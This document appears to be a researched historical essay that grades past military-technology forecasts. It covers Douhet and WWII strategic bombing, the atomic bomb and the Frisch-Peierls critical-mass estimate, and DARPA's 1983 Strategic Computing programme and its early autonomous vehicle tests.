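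Germany built strong radar defences of its own. The RAF disrupted them in July 1943 by dropping strips of metal foil, but the defences recovered. American commanders expected their heavily armed bombers to protect one another by flying in close formation, without fighter escorts. They tested this at Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town whose surrounding plants made about half of Germany's ball bearings. It was almost exactly the kind of small, vital target that the Air Corps Tactical School had recommended.

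On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 200 bombers to Schweinfurt and lost 36. On 14 October they sent 228 and lost 62, or 27 per cent, with another 138 damaged. At that rate, a force without replacements would fall to 28 per cent of its strength after four raids. The Americans suspended unescorted deep raids and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

Long-range escort fighters solved the problem. Portal had told Churchill in June 1941 that such fighters could never match short-range ones, and Churchill replied that this closed many doors. The P-51 Mustang, which had the range to accompany bombers deep into Germany, arrived in December 1943. Commanders soon told its pilots to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. From January to March 1944 the Allies claimed more than 1,100 German fighters a month. Germany could replace aircraft but not experienced pilots.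 German air generals said they had 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy invasion on the day of the landings in June.

Douhet was right that command of the air was worth having. He expected air forces to win it by bombing airfields and factories, but the Allies won it mainly by shooting down enemy fighters.

### German morale

British officials expected Germans to be less resilient than their own people. In December 1940 the Ministry of Information reported that Germans would not stand a quarter of the bombing that the British had taken.

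The bombing of Hamburg came closest to proving this. Over three nights in late July and early August 1943, the RAF destroyed about a third of the city's houses. *Limits of Air Power in the European Theater from 1943-1945* (Latimer, 2018) puts the dead at 40,000. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might bring the war to a rapid end. The RAF later wrecked many other cities, but no later raid was as great a shock.

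The United States Strategic Bombing Survey studied a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and found that their morale had fallen badly. They had lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and above all they wanted the war to end. The Survey concluded that they would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been allowed to. But they lived under a regime that in 1944 arrested one German in every thousand for a political offence. Absenteeism rose and productivity slipped late in the war, but most people kept going to work.

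Douhet never explained how miserable civilians would force a dictatorship to make peace. A worker in Essen had more to fear from refusing to work, which the police would certainly notice, than from a raid that might miss. Biddle similarly argues in her Strategic Studies Institute survey that the threat from the secret police was local and immediate, and could outweigh that from distant bombers.

The bombing was heavy enough to test the theory. In the second half of 1944 the Allies dropped 481,400 tons on Germany, or about 2,600 tons a day, more than four times the daily tonnage assumed in the British forecast of 1.8 million casualties in sixty days. Germany's casualties from bombing in the whole war were at least 305,000 killed and 780,000 wounded.

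### Why German output kept rising

German armaments production tripled after Speer took office in early 1942, even as the raids grew heavier. The Survey attributes this partly to spare capacity. Hitler had planned for short wars, so many factories still worked a single shift and employed few women. When bombs destroyed a machine, its owner could often switch to an idle one. Foreign workers, many of them forced labourers, cleared the rubble. Raids on cities also missed much of the industry, because most large plants stood on the outskirts.

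The raids on Schweinfurt cut the plants' output of bearings to 35 per cent of its earlier level in September 1943, but machine tools survived better than buildings. During the four months without raids, Germany spread production over more sites, drew on its stocks and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. Output was back to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production.

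Aircraft factories recovered even faster. In the last week of February 1944 the Americans dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on them, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than it had in January. It accepted 39,807 in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942.

Dispersal made German industry harder to bomb, but it also created a weakness that became clear later. A factory split among ten villages depends on trains to bring the parts together, so disrupting the railways could paralyse production.

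### Oil and railways

Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel in a small number of synthetic oil plants, most of which turned coal into petrol. The plants were huge and their parts were tightly connected, so Germany could not disperse them among smaller sites. They were producing 316,000 tons of fuel a month when the Allies began to attack them in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Output of aviation fuel alone fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

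Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs and new underground plants. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. This time the bombers kept returning, attacking Leuna 22 times. Its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

Bombing the Leuna oil plant took 6,552 flights and 18,328 tons of bombs. The British oil plan of January 1941 had assumed that 400 bombs of 500 pounds each, or 100 tons, would put a plant out of action for four months. At that rate, 300 tons, about a sixtieth of what Leuna needed, would have been enough for a year. Leuna was bigger and better defended than most plants, so the comparison is a little unfair to the planners. They were right to target oil, but they chose it three years before they had the means to destroy the plants.

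The fuel shortage then made further bombing easier. Germany cut back pilot training to save fuel, and badly trained pilots were less able to protect the oil plants.

In September 1944 the Allies also began a much heavier attack on railways and canals. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Most of German industry ran on coal, and coal from the Ruhr could no longer reach it. Total output held up fairly well until November, then fell every week until the end of the war. The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the economy.

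Planners also passed over a good target, Germany's power stations, because they thought the country could switch electricity from one region to another. The Survey found that it could not, and that destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 per cent of Germany's generating capacity.

### How much did bombing contribute to victory?

The Survey concluded that Allied air power was "decisive in the war in Western Europe". Its judgment covered much more than strategic bombing, including attacks on submarines and support for armies. It also admitted that German troops had not yet felt the full effects of the economic collapse when Allied armies overran them. Latimer thinks the effects came too slowly to be called decisive, and points out that Germany could still mount a major offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944.

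Other historians think the usual account gives too little credit to the bombing before 1944. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the RAF's attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 disrupted supplies of steel and parts and brought more than a year of rapid growth in armaments production to a halt. Biddle agrees in her Strategic Studies Institute survey that the campaign prevented a vast expansion of armaments production that would have helped Germany against the Soviet Union.

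The Survey had found only a modest effect, with Ruhr steel output down by about 10 per cent during the attacks. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Suppose a country makes 100 tanks a month and would have raised this to 130, but bombing holds it at 100. Comparing output before and after the raids shows no loss, while comparing it with what would have happened without them shows a loss of 30 tanks a month. Tooze's comparison is of the second kind, which is the better measure of what bombing achieved, but it depends on an estimate of growth that never took place.

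Germany used many guns, aircraft and people to defend itself against bombing. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips O'Brien argues that most German war production went to air and sea warfare rather than to the great land battles. An earlier article of his, which Latimer cites, describes how Germany pulled fighters back from every front in 1943 to protect its cities. Latimer adds that air defence took more than 10,000 guns and about 500,000 people. Not all of them would have made good infantry, since the gun crews came to include many schoolboys and older men, but the guns and aircraft would have been useful against the Soviet army.

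This effect was large, and it occurred even when bombers missed their targets. But the air war was also a heavy burden on the attackers. Britain devoted 40 to 50 per cent of its war production to its air forces and the United States 35 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in Germany. Together, the two Allies lost more than 158,000 airmen in Europe. They could sustain this because their combined economy was much larger than Germany's, whereas Italy, Douhet's own country, could not have.

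### Grading the forecast

How well strategic bombing performed depends on whether it is judged against Douhet's theory about attacking cities or the Air Corps Tactical School's theory about attacking key industries.

| Claim | Attacks on cities force a surrender | Attacks on key industries cripple the war effort |
|---|---|---|
| The technology will work | Held from about 1942 | Held from 1944 |
| It will have the stated effect | Failed | Failed for bearings and aircraft; held for oil and transport |
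| Opponents will not offset it | Failed in part: shelters and air defences reduced the damage | Failed until the Allies had escorts and returned to the same targets |
| All this will happen by a given time | Never came | Came about five years into the war |

Douhet's theory failed on the second claim, at least for conventional bombs. Germany surrendered three months before the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so its defeat is not evidence about atomic bombs. The American theory was wrong mainly about when bombing would cripple an industrial economy and what it would cost. Someone who read the Butt Report in 1941 and concluded that bombers would never do so would have been proved wrong within four years.

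Even then, the effect of bombing depended on armies. Soviet troops occupied Romania in August 1944 and cut off its oil, which left Germany relying even more on the synthetic fuel plants that the Allies were bombing. Lost territory accounted for nearly a third of the fall in German steel output in the second half of 1944. In early 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks had no fuel and the Soviet army overran them.

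## Did nuclear weapons prove the bombing theorists right?

On 6 August 1945 a single American B-29 bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The explosion and fires destroyed more than four square miles of the city and killed 60,000 to 70,000 people, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's 1946 report on the Pacific war. Many later estimates of the dead are higher. Conventional bombs had burned down 15 square miles of Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945, but that raid took hundreds of B-29s. This difference in the number of aircraft needed overturned much of what the war in Europe had shown about defence against bombers.

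### One bomber or 220

The Survey calculated that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with conventional weapons would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of bombs, including 500 tons of fragmentation bombs for killing people. Nagasaki, which the Americans attacked three days later, would have taken 125 B-29s. Both estimates assume the accuracy that American crews achieved in the last three months of the war. They also assume that the raids would have caught people as unprepared as the atomic bombs did, and in Hiroshima the all-clear had just sounded.

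The figure of 2,100 tons is far below the atomic bomb's yield, which was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT, because a single huge explosion wastes most of its energy on whatever is closest. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy, so splitting a bomb into $n$ smaller ones and spreading them out without overlap multiplies the area destroyed by $n^{1/3}$. For 15,000 one-ton bombs, that is a factor of about 25. The atomic bomb used its explosive energy inefficiently, but one aircraft could carry it.

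Suppose that 220 bombers attack a country, and that each atomic bomb does as much damage as the one at Hiroshima.

| Share of bombers stopped | Bombers that get through | Damage with conventional bombs | Damage with atomic bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 198 | 0.9 Hiroshimas | 198 Hiroshimas |
| 50% | 110 | 0.5 | 110 |
| 90% | 22 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.01 | 2 |

A defence that stops 90 per cent of conventional bombers has saved the city. Against atomic bombers, it has to stop all 220. If it stops each one with probability $p$, independently of the others, it stops them all with probability $p^{220}$. For a 90 per cent chance of doing so,

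$$p = 0.9^{1/220} \approx 0.9995$$

The defence can afford to miss about one bomber in 2,000.

In practice, a defence against conventional bombing needed to stop far less than 90 per cent of the bombers. Losing 27 per cent of one force at Schweinfurt led the Americans to suspend their deep raids. If a defence had shot down the same share of 220 atomic bombers before they reached their targets, about 160 would still have got through.

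Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, illustrated the point with Britain's best day against the V-1 flying bomb. On 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England. This result was excellent only because the four that reached London carried ordinary explosives.

The United States had only a handful of atomic bombs in 1945, so it could not yet have sent 220. The Survey warned that without plenty of bombs and control of the air, an atomic campaign might face the same problems as a conventional one. It thought that with both, the B-29s in the Mariana Islands could have destroyed every Japanese city of more than 30,000 people in a single day.

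### Brodie's verdict on Douhet

In *Implications for Military Policy*, an essay in his book *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie (1946) argued that the bomb's main effect was to concentrate violence into a short time. Air forces could already destroy cities, but only over months or years. Germany had used that time to disperse its factories, build up its defences and repair bomb damage, which a country that loses its cities in a day cannot do.

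Brodie (1954) later applied the same reasoning to Douhet in *Some Notes on the Evolution of Air Doctrine*. He judged that the Second World War had proved Douhet wrong on almost every important point, but he blamed Douhet's premises rather than his logic. Douhet had assumed that a small weight of bombs could destroy a city. If that were true, it would be reasonable to conclude that fighters could not stop enough bombers, that the war would be short and that armies would hardly matter. The assumption was false for high explosive but true for the atomic bomb, which Brodie called "a rescue of a completely unforeseen kind".

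He thought Douhet's theory would have gradually lost support without the atomic bomb. Jet bombers cost far more than the bombers of 1945 and would have had to fly much further to reach Soviet targets, so conventional bombing would have achieved even less for the money than it had against Germany.

Yet Brodie also thought that nuclear weapons might soon invalidate the theory they had saved. Douhet's advice to put up with the enemy's bombs while winning command of the air was reasonable when a raid might burn down a few districts. With hydrogen bombs, a country could win command of the air and still lose all its cities. Even a beaten air force might get a few bombers through, and Brodie expected that nobody would have command of the air once long-range missiles arrived. On this account, the theory fitted best in the few years when the United States had some atomic bombs and the Soviet Union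 had few or none. Brodie returned to Douhet's legacy in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959).

A Hoover Institution review of *The Absolute Weapon* objects that the book drew sweeping conclusions from two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions. The Survey's findings partly support this objection. Hiroshima's large factories, which made 74 per cent of its industrial output, stood on the edge of the city and could have been working almost normally within 30 days. At Nagasaki, about 400 people were in tunnel shelters, and everyone away from the entrances survived, even almost directly under the explosion. But the cities had taken some precautions. Hiroshima had evacuated more than a quarter of its people, and Nagasaki's tunnels had room for about 100,000. The tunnels were nearly empty because the warning system had failed, which could easily happen again when a single aircraft attacks.

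### The critical mass

Both Douhet and the physicists who proposed the atomic bomb made threshold arguments. Douhet set his threshold at a quarter of the First World War's destruction within eight days. He based it on his belief that civilians panic easily, and the only way to test it was to fight a war.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, had a much better argument. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, more than two new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so above a certain mass, called the critical mass, the neutrons multiply faster than they escape.

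Peierls had published a theory of critical mass in 1939, but according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into it because physicists had only rough values for the quantities involved. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, supplied the numbers for uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. They estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres through the metal before hitting a nucleus, and that the critical radius was 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimetres. At the density they assumed, 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the critical mass was

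$$\frac{4}{3}\pi \times 2.1^3 \times 15 \approx 580 \text{ grams}$$

which they rounded to 600.

They also worked out why such a lump would explode and not just melt. The number of neutrons would grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every four billionths of a second. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ atoms, so a single neutron would multiply into enough to split them all in about 56 of these steps. This would take less than a quarter of a millionth of a second, leaving the metal little time to fly apart.

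Frisch and Peierls expected a bomb's power to rise very steeply above the critical mass. They estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite, and that a one-kilogram bomb would be about 500 times weaker. Below the critical mass there would be no explosion.

Frisch and Peierls had the right mechanism but greatly underestimated the critical mass. In a shorter, non-technical paper written with the memorandum, they said that the only uncertainty was the critical size, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it. The critical mass of a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, more than 80 times their figure. Because mass depends on the cube of the radius, this error came from a radius about four times too small. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless finds their analysis fundamentally sound.

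The mistake affected their timeline. Frisch and Peierls thought that separating enough uranium might take several months in the best case, but the bomb took more than five years. Their low figure may still have helped start the work, and the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995* credits them with a role in setting up both the British and American bomb projects.

Their argument was also narrower than Douhet's, because a critical mass is the threshold for an explosion rather than for victory, and they said they were not competent to judge the bomb's strategic value. People still disagreed about that value after Hiroshima. In a letter to Physics Today, Torrey pointed out that the physicist Patrick Blackett thought a decisive result against the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs, while the journalist William Laurence thought fifty would be enough.

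### Experts who doubted the bomb

Before 1940, physicists had good reasons to doubt that an atomic bomb would work. In natural uranium, the common form of the metal absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to become explosive. Mixing in water slows the neutrons so that they split nuclei more readily, but each step of the reaction then takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second. At that rate, the container would burst before the reaction had released much more energy than an ordinary bomb. Frisch and Peierls accepted these arguments but avoided the problems by changing the material.

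Some experts still doubted the atomic bomb in 1945. President Truman recalled in his memoirs that Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, told him the bomb would never go off and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, which have no critical mass. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime uranium research, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

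### What made Japan surrender?

Japan was already close to defeat when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and it announced its surrender nine days later. American submarines and aircraft had sunk most of its merchant ships, and the Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have cut war production to 40 or 50 per cent below its 1944 peak by August 1945. Brodie thought Japan's weakness made it a poor test of Douhet's ideas, even though the surrender looked like the quick victory Douhet had promised.

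According to the Survey, the six men on Japan's Supreme War Direction Council agreed that the war should end but were split three to three over whether to accept unconditional surrender. The atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, and the Soviet Union entered the war on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki attack. Neither event changed the split, but the prime minister used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring the Emperor into the discussion, and the Emperor chose surrender.

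The Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. This judgment was counterfactual, and it suited the case for air power. The same report recommended giving the air force equal standing with the army and navy.

Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack mattered more than the bombs, because Japanese leaders had been hoping that Moscow would help them negotiate. Sadao Asada gives more weight to the bombs, which let the army blame its defeat on enemy science. The two shocks came within three days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

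Whichever side is right, Japanese civilians did not rise up and force their government to make peace, as Douhet had predicted. Of the Japanese people interviewed for the Survey, 64 per cent said they had felt unable to go on with the war before it ended, and most of them blamed air attack. Yet in the Survey's judgment, most people would have passively faced death if the Emperor had ordered it. Even in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, only 24 per cent of survivors said the bomb had made them feel unable to carry on.

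### Wars that nuclear weapons did not win

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. No defence could reliably stop nuclear weapons, but an opponent could offset them by threatening to strike back. Frisch and Peierls had foreseen this in 1940, when they wrote that the best reply to a German bomb would be a similar one. Brodie argued in 1946 that even a good chance of retaliation would make victory not worth the damage. The military had existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

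Nuclear weapons also did little for their owners in smaller wars. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989. The U.S. Naval Institute's *To Withstand the Firestorm* estimates that 6.7 million tons of bombs were dropped in south-east Asia between 1965 and 1973. That is about two and a half times what the Allies dropped in Europe during the Second World War. American leaders had nuclear weapons throughout but decided against using them because they feared a wider war and because the political damage would have been enormous. These wars are little evidence of what the weapons could have destroyed, but they show that a government may be unable to use a weapon that works.

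### Right early, or right by accident?

Overy (1992), in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, supports the view that the theorists were right but early. He writes that their theory had outpaced the technology and that the two matched again after 1945. Harold Macmillan, Britain's prime minister from 1957 to 1963, recalled that people in 1938 had thought of air warfare much as they later thought of nuclear war. Some interwar politicians expected bombing to keep getting more destructive. In 1932 the British foreign secretary asked the Cabinet to consider what aircraft might do in fifty years, given how far they had come in fifteen.

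That defence works for someone who predicted only that bombers would eventually become far more destructive, but Douhet insisted in 1921 that the bombs he needed already existed. He could not have had the atomic bomb in mind, because he died in 1930, two years before James Chadwick discovered the neutron. Douhet was right about what would follow if one aircraft could destroy a city, which was a real achievement, but he was wrong to think that the aircraft and bombs of his day came anywhere near that. Physicists later made it possible through work that had nothing to do with his theory.

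A sceptic in 1944 could have studied every raid on Germany and found no sign that nuclear weapons were coming. The relevant evidence concerned uranium, and the British and American governments were keeping most of it secret.

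## What did DARPA promise in 1983, and how was Strategic Computing meant to work?

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983, described computers that would see, understand speech and reason about what to do next. DARPA admitted that these computers did not exist yet, whereas Douhet had insisted in 1921 that the aircraft and bombs he needed already did. The agency proposed to create the computers in about ten years, expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and wrote that they "could fundamentally change the nature of future conflicts".

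### AI in the early 1980s

AI had only recently come back into favour at DARPA. According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, the agency's director in the mid-1970s demanded practical military results and cut funding for speech research when it missed its targets. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, recalls that by the early 1980s expert systems and software for understanding images and speech were "showing great promise".

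An expert system is a program that reasons from hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Suppose an engineer gives one these two rules for watching over an aircraft:

- If hydraulic pressure is falling and the pump is running, there is a leak.
- If there is a leak and the fluid will run out before the flight ends, advise the pilot to land early.

The program compares the rules with the readings from the aircraft. When the conditions of the first rule hold, the rule "fires" and adds a new fact, the leak, which may then allow the second rule to fire. The program can show the pilot the chain of rules behind its advice, and an engineer can add a rule without rewriting the rest. But if the pressure gauge breaks, the program will report a leak, because nobody has given it a rule about broken gauges. Getting the rules from the specialists was already the slowest part of the work.

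Companies were using expert systems to analyse oil wells and maintain locomotives. The Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation, notes that these programs were making money while more general kinds of AI were not.

DARPA had a military reason to want rules that people could change quickly. In a recent conflict, one side had a computer-controlled radar for tracking aircraft. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to confuse it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the radar wavered around the middle of the group until it lost them all. The fix was simple, but programmers had to write it back home and send it to the radar sites, which took several days. DARPA hoped that expert systems would let forces adapt to such countermeasures much faster.

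Computer chips were improving too, and manufacturers could already put hundreds of thousands of transistors on one chip. But most computers still had a single processor that worked through a problem one step at a time, and DARPA thought better circuits would speed these machines up by at most 20 to 30 per cent a year. Over ten years, that would make them between $1.2^{10} \approx 6$ and $1.3^{10} \approx 14$ times faster. The plan needed improvements of a thousand times or more, so it depended on computers with many processors working in parallel.

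Competition from Japan made the program seem urgent. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with human-like intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, warned Congress that the United States was about to lose a technology it had invented. DARPA's leaders visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong track, but they cited the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," the agency's director, Robert Cooper, later told Roland and Shiman.

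### The pyramid

DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid in which each layer supported the one above. The bottom layer was infrastructure, the shared equipment and services that researchers needed. It included computer networks, research machines and a service for sending chip designs to a factory electronically.

The next layer was microelectronics. Most of the chips would be silicon, but DARPA also planned production lines for gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that better withstands the radiation from a nuclear explosion. John Alic writes in *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book for Issues in Science and Technology, that most observers thought DARPA turned to gallium arsenide because another Pentagon programme had a near-monopoly on silicon chip research.

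The next layer above the chips was computer architecture, the arrangement of processors and memory. DARPA wanted machines for processing radar, sonar and images to reach a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade. It also wanted general-purpose machines with 1,000 processors, when the few multiprocessor computers on the market had only a handful.

The fourth layer was AI software. Expert systems had 2,000 rules on average and fired 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA aimed for 30,000 rules, firing at 12,000 a second. For the other kinds of software it set targets by fiscal year:

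| Year | Vision | Speech | Written language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise crude objects in simple terrain | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise | Understand some commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, in low noise | Understand a paragraph of intelligence about an air threat |
| 1989 | | 200 words from any speaker, in severe noise and under high stress | |
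| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | | Hold a conversation with a user about a plan |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker, in moderate noise | |
| 1993 | | | Understand streams of text and help several users plan |

Some of these targets are much easier to check than others. Anyone can count the words in a vocabulary, although the speech targets give no acceptable error rate. It is harder to judge whether a vehicle can carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings, because it might succeed on a clear day and fail in the rain.

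### Three machines for three services

Three military applications, one for each service, were near the top of the pyramid. DARPA planned a series of increasingly difficult demonstrations for each, on timelines that ran to 1993.

The Army's project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle. DARPA's example was a robot scout that would drive up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan its own route from a digital map, avoid obstacles, identify targets when it arrived and report what it had found. Navigation alone would need about 6,500 rules, firing at a rate of 7,000 a second. Firing one rule could take tens of thousands of computer instructions. Even at 10,000 instructions per rule, navigation would require 70 million instructions a second, about twice what the most powerful conventional computers could execute.

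Vision was a much bigger problem. A university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. At 60 kilometres an hour a vehicle covers about 16.7 metres a second, so to analyse the scene once per metre it would need computing

$$900 \times 16.7 \approx 15{,}000$$

times faster, even if open country were as simple as a corridor. DARPA gave two estimates of the power required. One was 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, and the other, for the vehicle's long-range objectives, was a trillion. Conventional computers reached 30 to 40 million, so the shortfall was anywhere from 250 times to about 30,000 times. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet at most and use less than a kilowatt.

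The Air Force's Pilot's Associate was to be an electronic crew member for a fighter. It would take over routine chores, detect early signs of a malfunction, adjust the controls if a wing was damaged, and pass on experienced pilots' tactics to a novice on the first day of combat. According to the Good Science Project, early studies by contractors divided the job among five expert systems, which covered mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the situation around it, tactics and communication with the pilot. DARPA thought the associate would have to process rules perhaps 100 times faster than existing systems. The pilot would talk to it through a face mask, in noise of up to 115 decibels, so the speech targets included recognizing a small vocabulary in very loud noise.

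The Navy's battle management system called for the most ambitious reasoning. It would show the commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts a picture of the battle and suggest what the enemy was trying to do. It would then propose responses, simulate the likely result of each and explain its recommendations. Once the commander chose a response, the system would write the operation plan and send it out. DARPA estimated that this would take 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second. The system was also supposed to correct its own rules after each phase of a battle, although elsewhere in the plan DARPA described learning from experience as a future extension.

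DARPA was more specific about what these machines would do than about how they would affect a war. Its main military claim was that they would help American forces defend themselves against larger armies. It is therefore easier to judge whether the plan's technology worked, and when, than whether it had the promised military effect.

### Kahn against Cooper

The plan combined two incompatible ideas of how to run the research. Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, had helped design the internet's protocols. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He expected a broad investment in them to produce useful military systems, but thought nobody could know in advance which ones or when. He compared research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, which was needed because the explorers could not describe beforehand what they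 would find.

Kahn made his first written proposal in September 1982, asking for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He expected only one or two specific military applications to get properly started in that time.

Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run a NASA space centre, agreed with Kahn about the technology but not about how to sell it to Congress. He had consulted members and their aides, who told him that a request that large needed a clear and hard-hitting case. A "technology base" meant little to them. Cooper wanted to tell them what a commander in the field would get, when, and how they could check progress.

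Both men had good arguments. A researcher who can promise a particular result by a particular year is probably not attempting anything very new, but without a target it is hard to tell slow progress from failure.

While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan around the applications. Kahn found the new version inflammatory and agreed to supply its timelines only if it named no authors. To fill them in, he asked researchers around the country what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Most belonged to the circle that DARPA already funded. They knew the subject better than anyone else, but they also stood to benefit if Congress liked the answers.

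The final plan reversed the logic of the pyramid. Kahn had expected better chips to make better computers possible, and so on up to the applications. In the final plan, the applications set the requirements for the software, the software for the computers, and the computers for the chips.

This was a problem for the engineers working on the applications, who had to start before the layers below were ready. Using existing parts in the vehicle would do little to advance the technology, but if they designed it around parts that researchers had only promised, a delay in one layer could hold up everything above it. Roland and Shiman find that the plan did not explain how DARPA would coordinate the layers. A draft from July 1983 had conceded that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", whose timing DARPA could not plan.

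Congress approved the programme in December 1983.

### The critics

Computer scientists mostly welcomed the money, which added to DARPA's existing research budget, but doubted the promises. At a conference in 1985, one participant called the programme "already a success" because "we've got the money".

The most public opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began in 1981 as an electronic discussion about nuclear war among staff at a Xerox research centre. Its members said DARPA was building "killer robots". The charge had some basis. The plan's main example was an unarmed scout, but DARPA also listed weapons delivery among the missions for such vehicles. The critics asked who would write a robot's rules for opening fire, and how it would recognise friendly troops or children in its path.

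They also thought AI was too unreliable to trust with such decisions. Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer who had helped design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, said the field had been "full of false promises and hype". Both objections could be right at once, because an army may deploy a weapon that works in most tests but fails in a situation its designers did not foresee.

The group worried most about nuclear weapons. President Reagan had announced his plan for a missile defence in March 1983, and many people assumed that Strategic Computing was secretly part of it. DARPA wrote that a missile defence would have to react so fast that it would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. When two senators pressed Cooper on whether a president would have time to make an informed decision, he dismissed the question as hypothetical. Privately, he did not believe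 the missile defence would work.

Some of the sharpest technical criticism came from the Pentagon's own review. In December 1984 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the department on technology, endorsed the three applications, but two members dissented. Robert Everett, who had worked on the first national air defence computers, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster machines. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that the programme would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems not ready to be solved. He instead recommended powerful microcomputers, which commercial competition was already improving.

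## What did Strategic Computing deliver, and why did machine intelligence not arrive?

DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to records that Roland and Shiman obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The program produced speech recognition that met its targets, planning software that the Navy used every day, and some of the first parallel computers to sell commercially, but not a robot scout, an electronic crew member for fighter pilots or a general machine intelligence.

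### The land vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. It was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, nine feet wide and ten feet high, with a video camera at the front. One program looked for the edges of the road in each picture and calculated the centre line. A second program used that line to plot a course, and could continue for a short distance using stored data if the picture could not be interpreted.

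The results below come from Roland and Shiman and from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

| Date | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Fairly straight paved road | 1,016 metres at about 3.5 km/h |
| November 1985 | Road with a sharp curve and a turn at a junction | Passed; required 10 km/h on the straight and 3 km/h on the curve |
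| 1986 | Road | 4 km at 10 km/h |
| August 1987 onwards | Open country | Several kilometres at 3.5 to 5 km/h, with about 75 per cent of runs completed |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic bins in the way | Average 14 km/h, top speed 20 km/h, up to 8 km/h around the bins |

Leighty and Lane list the vehicle's planned demonstrations, which included avoiding obstacles on a road at up to 20 km/h in 1986 and crossing open desert at up to 5 km/h in 1987. The vehicle was about a year late with the first and roughly on time with the second.

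But the tests were easier than they sound. In May 1985 the vehicle covered 14 per cent of the course without using its vision system. Off the road, it could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the engineers chose routes without smaller obstacles. Ditches remained a serious problem. A person in a pickup truck drove the same cross-country course at 10 km/h.

The vision system also behaved differently from day to day. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the road all interfered with it, as did the low autumn sun glittering off pebbles in the tarmac.

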